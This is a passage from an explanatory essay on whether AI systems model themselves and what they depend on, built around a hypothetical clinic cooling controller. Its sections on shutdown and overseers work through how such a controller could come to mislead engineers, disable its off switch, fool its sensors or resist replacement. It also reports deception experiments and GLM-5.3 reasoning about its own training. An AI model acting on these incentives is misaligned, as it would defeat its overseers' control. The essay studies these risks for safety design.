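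The formula belongs to active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their predictions come true, so a goal is a kind of prior. If the controller's prior strongly predicts a working booking system, the controller will act to keep it working. But the designer has to put that prediction in the prior, because the joint form does not supply it. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to ensure benevolent motives, and they add a separate formula for care. It includes other beings' well-being and gives extra weight to evidence of their distress. An agent that notices distress quickly could use this to exploit people as well as to help them, so the preference for people to be well still has to come from the prior.

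Emptiness may even work against care. Laukkonen and colleagues represent it by raising the prior to a power $\alpha$, and they suggest lowering $\alpha$ so that no single goal dominates. If the prior favours a working booking system over a broken one by 9 to 1, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 reduces this to 3 to 1, and setting it to 0 removes the preference. Lowering $\alpha$ weakens concern for patients as much as it weakens an obsession with saving electricity, so a designer would have to exempt care from the change.

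### What the prompting experiments measured

Laukkonen and colleagues also tested their principles by giving them as instructions to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They took 100 potentially harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and added a different contemplative instruction in each condition. One of these instructions, "prior relaxation", is a version of emptiness in which the model first reflects on its biases.

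| Instruction | Mean safety score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

Every improvement except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. But GPT-4o also graded the answers, and 40% of the score was for depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance, a style the instructions encouraged. A rise of about 38 points on those three criteria alone would account for the whole difference between the top and bottom rows.

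The experiment also can't separate the effect of a wider sense of self from the effect of better values. The non-duality instruction told the model that self and other are not fundamentally separate, but also to "avoid adversarial behaviors driven by self-centered priorities". A plain request to consider everybody's interests might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test one. The requests didn't put the model's own survival at stake, so the scores give little evidence about whether non-duality would stop a system from fighting to survive.

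In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, Shimo tested a similar instruction on three language models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two controllers' game. Each model played 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies. One strategy always defected, so the best reply was always to defect.

| Model | Cooperation with a constant defector, before | After | Final score, after |
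|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 5% | 95% | 1 to 96 |
| Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) | 10% | 20% | 16 to 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 15 to 40 |

Shimo ran each match only once, so the differences between models may be partly due to chance. The result for Qwen 2.5 still shows that more cooperation does not always mean more protection. A controller that behaved this way would keep giving up power to a neighbour that always took extra, which would harm the clinic.

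Better reasoning alone does not seem to make a model care about others. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. They also cite studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. These models can presumably represent the other player's losses, but they still defect.

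### Self-other overlap

Laukkonen and colleagues suggest another way to put non-duality into a language model, which is to change the network directly. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, had already tried this. Their method gives a model two nearly identical sentences, one about itself and one about somebody else, and records the activations (the numbers passing through the network) at one layer. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $n$ activations for the two sentences, training reduces

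$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2$$

In the test story, the model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal the same expensive object, and Bob asks the model which room it is in. If the model recommends the room with a cheap object, that counts as deception. Carauleanu and colleagues trained each of three models five times and tested each trained version on 250 variations of the story.

| Model | Deceptive answers, before | When asked to be honest | After training |
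|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys (78 billion) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

After training, the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. In a separate test, Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Two models answered perfectly, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time. Scores on a general test of ability fell slightly for the two larger models.

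However, the training sentences were very close to the test. In one pair, one sentence had the model wanting to steal an item and suggesting a room to itself, and the other had Bob wanting to steal it and the model suggesting a room to him. A model that wants the item should send itself to the right room. Making the two cases more alike could therefore teach it to send Bob there too, without making it care about him or the owner of the house. In a treasure-hunt story that the training did not cover, deception fell from about 100% to zero for the two larger models but stayed at 99.7% for Mistral. In another story, about escaping from a locked room, Mistral still deceived Bob 59% of the time.

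Related work on detecting lies is another reason to doubt that such training generalises widely. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic trained language models to report whether they had just lied. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, their performance rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. Their performance was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

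In Carauleanu and colleagues' second experiment, a blue agent in a simple simulated world knows which of two landmarks is the goal. A red agent doesn't know, so it follows the blue agent, which earns extra reward for luring it to the wrong landmark. The researchers trained the blue agent to have similar activations whether or not the red agent was in view. A second term in the training objective kept the blue agent's movements close to what they had been. After this training, the blue agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive.

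But if the activations in the two cases became identical, the blue agent would not respond to the red agent at all. It would stop luring the red agent into a trap, but it would also fail to notice if the red agent needed help. This kind of overlap would not suit the clinic, which needs a controller that responds when its patients' situation changes.

A better version might make an agent treat others as it treats itself. The agent would then protect them only as well as it protects itself.

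### Whether an agent's self-care reaches its hardware

Demski (2025) explains an argument by the researcher Sahil that AI systems may be bad at protecting themselves for some time in *What, if not agency?*, and gives a fuller version in *Questioning Computationalism*. In the fuller version, someone lying in bed adjusts the blankets and the window to stay at a comfortable temperature. Without their knowledge, aliens scan the person and the room and simulate both perfectly on a computer. The simulated person goes on adjusting simulated blankets. They will cease to exist if the computer overheats, but nothing they think or do is directed at the computer's temperature.

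Living things care for the material they are made of, and Sahil argues that copying their computation onto another material breaks this connection. A simulated organism in pain would attend to its virtual organs and not to the failing chip it runs on. He expects language models to be similarly "stuck in simulation". The models can already resist shutdown in some situations, but he predicts that this ability will not automatically keep up with their other abilities. An otherwise superintelligent system might know how to protect itself but lack the motivation to do it.

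Sahil compares such a system to people born unable to feel pain, who he thinks die younger because they are not moved to look after themselves. Demski is unsure about this explanation. These people may just not know when they are injured. A designer would need to know which explanation applied to the controller, because an extra sensor would supply missing information but not motivation.

Demski accepts that the simulation breaks the reference but thinks the reference is easy to repair, because someone can tell the simulated person about the computer. Sahil claims only that the repair is difficult, not that it is impossible. The difficulty probably depends on how the agent makes decisions.

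Suppose the engineers move the cooling controller to a hotter server without telling it. It still believes that full load is safe for its processor, so it values full load at 60 and throttling at 56, and chooses full load. If the engineers correct this belief, and the chance of overheating is 20% as in the earlier example, the value of full load falls to 52, and the controller throttles the servers with no change to its goals. Demski's reply works well for an agent that plans this way. A controller that had only learned to react to one sensor on its old server would keep reacting to that sensor even if it were told about the move. It would need new training, as Sahil's argument suggests.

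A reader of Demski's essay suggests training an AI system on signals such as processor temperature and battery health, with objectives that make those signals matter. The system would then care about its hardware in the same functional sense as a simulated person cares about simulated temperature. Sahil objects that sensors can convey information but can't convey care. Demski answers that reinforcement learning has a separate reward channel, which shapes what an agent cares about.

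The clinic only needs the controller to keep its processor cool reliably. The harder problem is that a controller rewarded for low temperature readings might blow cold air at the sensor alone, if it could, instead of cooling the processor. An agent that has never experienced the consequences of fooling its own sensors may have no evidence that this is a mistake, and it could not learn from an overheating that destroyed it.

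### Protection against shutdown

If Demski is right that the repair is easy, a good model of an agent's dependencies could make it protect itself too well. Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of shutdown by $\Delta$. If the agent expects a value of $V_{\text{on}}$ when it keeps running and $V_{\text{off}}$ when it does not, the precaution is worthwhile when

$$\Delta\,(V_{\text{on}} - V_{\text{off}}) > c$$

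Most long-term goals make $V_{\text{on}}$ larger than $V_{\text{off}}$, because an agent that has stopped can do nothing more to achieve them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, since agents with different final goals end up with similar intermediate ones. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others possible. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the best outcome for a given goal, staying on is better for 90% of goals. Designers do not choose goals at random, so the figure only illustrates how an agent could come to protect itself without anybody intending it to.

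A better model of its dependencies strengthens this tendency because the agent learns what could stop it and finds precautions that take fewer resources or work better. The controller needs its power supply, its program file and the engineers' goodwill to keep running, so losing any of them could stop it. The same calculation that leads it to request a spare battery could lead it to block an update.

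The effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the controller earns 10 units of reward a day, disabling its off switch uses up 5, and there is a 10% chance that the engineers will switch it off tonight for good. A controller that counts only today's reward loses 5 by disabling the switch and gains nothing. One that counts the next 30 days also loses 5, but expects to gain $0.1 \times 30 \times 10 = 30$. Another reader of *What, if not agency?* thought this explained why language models accept shutdown so easily, since they mostly pursue short-term goals. On this view, models would protect themselves more as they took on longer tasks, whether or not they had any special connection to their hardware.

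Sahil could reply that the calculation assumes an agent that acts on what it knows. The planning agents in the theory do this by definition, but a trained network may not. Relying on this gap between knowledge and action for safety would be unwise, because developers who want agents to finish long tasks have good reason to close it.

### Overseers as dependencies

If the controller knows that it depends on its engineers, it has a reason to keep them healthy and willing to work on it, which might make it safer. But the engineers can also switch it off. Suppose the controller's future is worth 100 with their repairs and 60 without them, and the probability that they would switch it off is 0.1.

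| Arrangement | Value to the controller |
|---|---|
| Engineers repair it and can switch it off | 90 |
| Engineers repair it but cannot switch it off | 100 |
| No engineers | 60 |
| No engineers, but machines do most repairs | 95 |

The controller prefers being under the engineers' control to having no engineers. It would most prefer that they keep repairing it but be unable to stop it, so it has a reason to mislead them or disable the switch. If machines take over most repairs, the controller does better without the engineers than under their control. Knowing that it depends on people gives the controller a reason to protect them only while it needs them, and no reason to respect their judgement.

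Even if the controller's self included the engineers, the controller might resist their decision to stop it. It could treat the decision as its own, or as a fault in one of its parts that it should try to correct, much as an immune system attacks infected cells.

Sahil's alternative is to make AI systems part of what he calls networks of care. For example, when somebody falls ill, their immune system responds first, then perhaps the person, their family and their doctors. If a driver is on the wrong side of the road, passengers shout, other drivers honk, and eventually the police arrive. In the server room, the network might consist of a temperature alarm, an engineer on call and a receptionist who phones patients when the system is down. Sahil wants technology to strengthen such networks and respond to the concerns within them. He describes all AI risks as forms of indifference, meaning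 that somebody's concern fails to change what the system or its user does.

This is a useful description of what the clinic needs, because no single person or program has to foresee every problem. But Demski notes that people and machines can fool or overpower these networks. For example, a controller with a detailed model of the network would know how warm the room could get before the alarm sounded. Demski also points out that Sahil's plan assumes AI systems will not betray people while they are joining the network.

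### Preferences to specify separately

The designer therefore has to give the controller preferences that its model does not supply. For each group of dependents, it needs a positive weight and a measure of how they are doing, such as bookings or one of the measures of human power. In the cold-air example, any weight above 0.1 per booking would have protected the clinic.

The controller also needs a preference about being stopped. The designer could compensate it for shutdown by giving it the 100 units it would otherwise have earned. The top two rows of the table would then both be worth 100, and the controller would have no reason to disable the switch. It would also have no reason to maintain the switch, so if maintenance reduced its reward by even 1 unit, it would let the switch fail. If the designer raised the compensation to 110, the controller would do better by provoking the engineers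 into switching it off. A separate reward for keeping the switch working, whether or not anyone uses it, would avoid some of these problems.

Finally, the designer has to limit what the controller may do to keep itself running. If the controller valued its own operation only for the sake of the clinic, it would accept a replacement it judged better for the clinic. But if it wrongly rated itself at 90 and a better successor at 85, it would resist the change out of concern for the patients. So the designer would also need to make the engineers' decision binding even when the controller's estimate disagrees with it.

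## Testing whether a system has such a model

A log of fan commands does not show whether the controller that issued them has a model of what it depends on. A controller that predicts that heat will cause errors in its own processor and one that has only learned that hot afternoons bring low rewards could give identical commands for years. Their commands would differ only when something changed, such as when engineers moved the program to a server that tolerates heat.

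An examiner therefore has to interfere with the system. Four results would count as evidence of a self-model that covers dependencies and dependents:

- The system predicts its own behaviour better than an outside observer with the same data.
- It adjusts when a dependency changes.
- It correctly anticipates how its actions will affect its dependents.
- It fails in specific ways when the examiner disables its self-model.

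### Robots that model their bodies

The clearest cases of adjustment come from robots. In *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models that could explain the result. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different results, so that the outcome would rule some of them out. Once it had a good model, it used it to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a new way to walk.

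Newer robots learn such models from video. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2025), Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson had a robot learn the shape and motion of its body from brief recordings of its own movements. It could then plan movements, detect damage and recover from it. Another 2025 system, by Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues, uses video of a robot carrying out random commands to learn how each visible point on the robot's body responds to each motor. It works even for soft robots, which are hard to describe with equations.

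These are self-models in a narrow sense. A broken leg changes what a command does but not how the robot's computer chooses commands. The model leaves out the computer, so the robot could not predict that it would choose badly if its processor overheated.

### A network that uses its actions without recording them

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) looked for self-knowledge inside a network small enough to study one component at a time. The network carries 192 internal values from step to step and predicts the next values of four wavy signals. At first it only predicted the signals, but Ye then let its output change one of them, so that it was partly predicting the effects of its own actions.

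The network learned to allow for these effects, but it kept almost no readable record of having acted. Ye switched the actions on and off in bursts and trained the network to mark the 50 steps after each burst as "recently acted". A simple readout of the network's internal values detected only 12.3% of those steps. Making the actions 1.5 times as strong added 1.9 percentage points. Detection rose to 56.5% when Ye gave the network one extra input, a running average of how strongly it had recently acted.

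Ye also compared two predictors that differed only in whether they received the network's current action. Receiving the action cut the prediction error by about 81%, with or without the extra input. So the network could make good use of its own action while storing little about it in readable form. Similarly, failing to find a self-description in the cooling controller's memory would not show that the controller does not use information about its own behaviour.

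In another test, which came close to disabling a self-model, Ye replaced the action with zero in the predictor's input while the real action still affected the signal. The error grew 17-fold. Before the network had learned to act, the same test had no effect because its actions were too small to matter. The test can also mislead by overstating how much knowing the action helps. Some networks settled on a nearly constant action, and replacing it with zero multiplied their error by more than 100, although knowing the action gave them almost no advantage.

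In another experiment, Ye trained two networks to record whether they were currently acting. One network's internal state determined its actions, while the other received random actions with the same statistics. The first reached 95.3% accuracy and the second 91.9%. After Ye removed this part of the training, the first still scored 94.9%, but the second fell to 53.9%, close to guessing. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of itself only while it helps with prediction. That may be right, but most of the results come from a single training run on simple signals.

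### Language models that predict and describe themselves

Language models are easy to question about themselves, but their answers can mislead because they have read a great deal about how people and AI systems describe themselves. In a test designed by Binder and colleagues, researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and train a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer of its behaviour lacks.

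Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. Training made both much better at judging claims about themselves, but in each case the other model judged those claims just as well. In a different test, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

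A model's advantage in predicting itself may not come from looking inward. Song and colleagues found that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the results to show that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, but not that they are aware of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model can work out the response it would give and then read the answer off that response. The cooling controller could predict its command at 30°C this way by applying its rule to 30°C, without any description of itself. The paper also found that, in the tests it studied, a linear classifier given only the input performed as well as the models.

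A self-model does not require privileged access either. The controller could learn from its own logs that it makes mistakes above 80°C, and its self-model would be just as useful even if an engineer could learn the same thing from those logs.

A language model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is very like a dependency. The model does not receive this setting as input, but Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify it after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes the reply by Song and colleagues, who found that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and that a different model reading the same text judges the temperature just as well. The model seems to infer the setting from its output, as the engineers could infer a fault from odd fan commands.

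Concept injection is a stronger test because it changes the model's internal state directly. Researchers add the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while the model handles an unrelated question. They then ask whether it notices anything unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections, with almost no false alarms. Other researchers trained models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and to name the concept 71.2% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models without such training may detect only that something has changed and guess what it was.

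Heat could alter the controller's memory in a similar way. A detector might catch only one fault in five, but the engineers could trust its alarms.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that accurate answers are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence that the report and the behaviour share an internal cause. A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

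### A model that considers its successors

All of these experiments asked the system about itself or trained it to respond. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a language model reasoning about its own training without being asked to. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, noticed this while reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned that developers might use its outputs for training, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do, even in tests that did not mention training or future models.

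GLM-5.3 was treating a later version of itself as a dependent, in the sense used for the cooling controller. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could let a model keep bad goals by behaving well during training. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward. OpenAI describes similar reasoning during the training of an internal model, which sometimes asked for its outputs to be left out of training or for a run to get a negative reward.

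These transcripts are better evidence than answers to direct questions, because nobody prompted the reasoning. But a model could have learned to reason this way from text about AI training, without knowing how its own training works. A researcher could check by having the model predict how training on a particular transcript would change its behaviour, then training a copy on it.

### What competence proves

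An examiner could skip much of this work if competence alone proved that an agent had a self-model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently competent agent must have a model of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Each goal is a sequence of at most $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

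The proof shows how an observer can recover the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose fast fans return a hot room to normal within a minute with probability 0.7, and the observer doesn't know this. The observer gives the controller the goal of trying fast fans in a hot room ten times and succeeding either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. The controller's first action commits it to one of these two branches.

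| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ successes | Chance of more than $r$ | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

An optimal controller switches branches at $r = 7$, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10 without ever measuring the room. For an agent that is less than optimal, the error of the estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

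$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.02 for depth 1,001. This bound does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because their choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where it recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

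The recovered model gives the consequences of each action but not which action the agent will choose, so it is not a self-model. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* makes this distinction precise, and notes that information that is enough to predict observations from actions may not be enough to predict the agent's own actions. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it does not cover environments where the agent can be permanently shut down.

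The theorem could still cover a hardware fault that changes a command after the controller has chosen it. If the processor's temperature is part of the state, and heat sometimes reverses commands, a competent controller must have learned how often this happens. It would learn this as a fact about the room, as hardened AIXI does. The theorem cannot cover damage to the choice itself, because it treats the policy as a fixed function of the history and the goal.

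Richens and colleagues add that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. Levine makes a similar point about an earlier theorem on causal models, which does not show whether the agent represents the model internally.

Several papers have extended the result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers agents that act at random and cannot see the whole state, provided $\delta$ is less than 1/2. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent still has to judge which branch is likelier. It would not hold if the goals referred only to what the agent observes. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents need at least partial models, covering the states and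 actions that matter for what they are trying to do. Such a model could easily omit the agent's own processor. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their task from experience, so whatever they know about the world must be in their memory.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Suppose a controller's sensors show the same readings on two afternoons, but its processor made errors an hour before one of them. A "fast" command will speed up the fans with probability 0.9 on the afternoon without errors and 0.1 on the other. If the controller's memory is the same on both afternoons, it has to make the same bet about whether the command will work, and it wins half its bets on average instead of 90%. A controller that does well on these bets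 must therefore have stored some trace of its processor's errors.

To do well at its tasks, an agent only has to keep the distinctions that those tasks test, so a designer who wants it to have a self-model has to include tasks that test for one. In Nayebi's tests, the agent's actions are dictated after it places its bet, so it never has to predict its own choices. A theorem about full self-models would need bets on what the agent will choose freely, and nobody seems to have proved such a theorem.

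### A test plan for the cooling controller

The engineers could run the following tests on a replica of the server room with a simulated clinic, comparing three controllers. The first has the full model, the second has learned only correlations between readings, commands and rewards, and the third has learned to talk about itself.

The outside observer could be an exact copy of the controller, running on a cool server with the same readings. This deals with the objection about similar models, because no other model could be more similar to the controller. Suppose a fault changes 20% of the controller's commands. A copy that assigns probability 0.99 to the intended command has an average squared error of 0.196, while a controller that accounts for its own error rate and assigns 0.8 has an error of 0.160. If the faults are independent, about 160 commands would be enough to make chance an unlikely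 explanation for the difference.

To intervene on a dependency, the engineers could use two servers that run nothing except the controller. Server A makes errors above 70°C and server B above 90°C, and all three controllers have this information. The engineers then announce that the controller will move from B to A. The facts about the room stay the same, and only the server that the controller depends on changes. They repeat the test ten times, choosing the server at random each time. A controller that guessed would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of protecting the right server all ten times.

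To test the clinic's controller, the engineers should ask it for forecasts instead of watching what it does, because it can understand its dependents without caring about them. They ask how many bookings the clinic would handle each day if the controller stopped. In the earlier example, the answer is 20 with the present staff and 60 if the clinic rehires the people who used to take bookings by hand. In the simulation, the engineers rehire those people, repeat the question, and then stop the controller to check the forecast.

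The last intervention changes only the self-model. The earlier plan to run the fans slowly for an hour is worthwhile only if the controller speeds them up afterwards. The engineers lower the controller's stored probability that it will do this from 0.95 to 0.7, which reduces the plan's value from 1.4 to −1.6. For comparison, they also make an equally large change to an estimate unrelated to the controller.

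| Test | Full model | Correlations only | Talks about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast its own commands against a copy | Wins when its server is faulty | Ties | Ties, but may sound certain |
| Move it to a less tolerant server | Cools that server more from the start | Keeps its old habits until errors reduce its reward | Names the right server, but cools it as before |
| Rehire the clinic's staff | Forecast rises from 20 to 60 | Forecast stays the same | Mentions harm to patients, but its numbers do not follow the staffing |
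| Lower its stored reliability | Rejects the slow-fan plan, and its other forecasts stay the same | Has no such estimate to change | Reports less confidence, but makes the same choice |

A system with a full model would not pass every test in every set-up. If the sensors already report everything relevant about the processor, the copy has the same information and should do equally well. The last test requires the engineers to find the stored estimate, and Ye's network shows that a system can use facts about itself without storing them in a readable form. The engineers could instead cut the controller off from its record of past commands, while making sure that it was acting enough for the loss to matter. Even then, a lack of effect would not prove that the system had no self-model, because some of the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have one but ignore it when planning.

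Training can also spoil the tests. If the engineers trained new versions of the controller on these four tests, a version that had only learned correlations might pass by memorizing the answers. They would need to leave some servers, staffing levels and faults out of training and save them for the final test. They should also mix the tests with ordinary days and not announce them, because a controller that reasoned about its successors as GLM-5.3 does might behave differently if it knew the result would decide next month's version.
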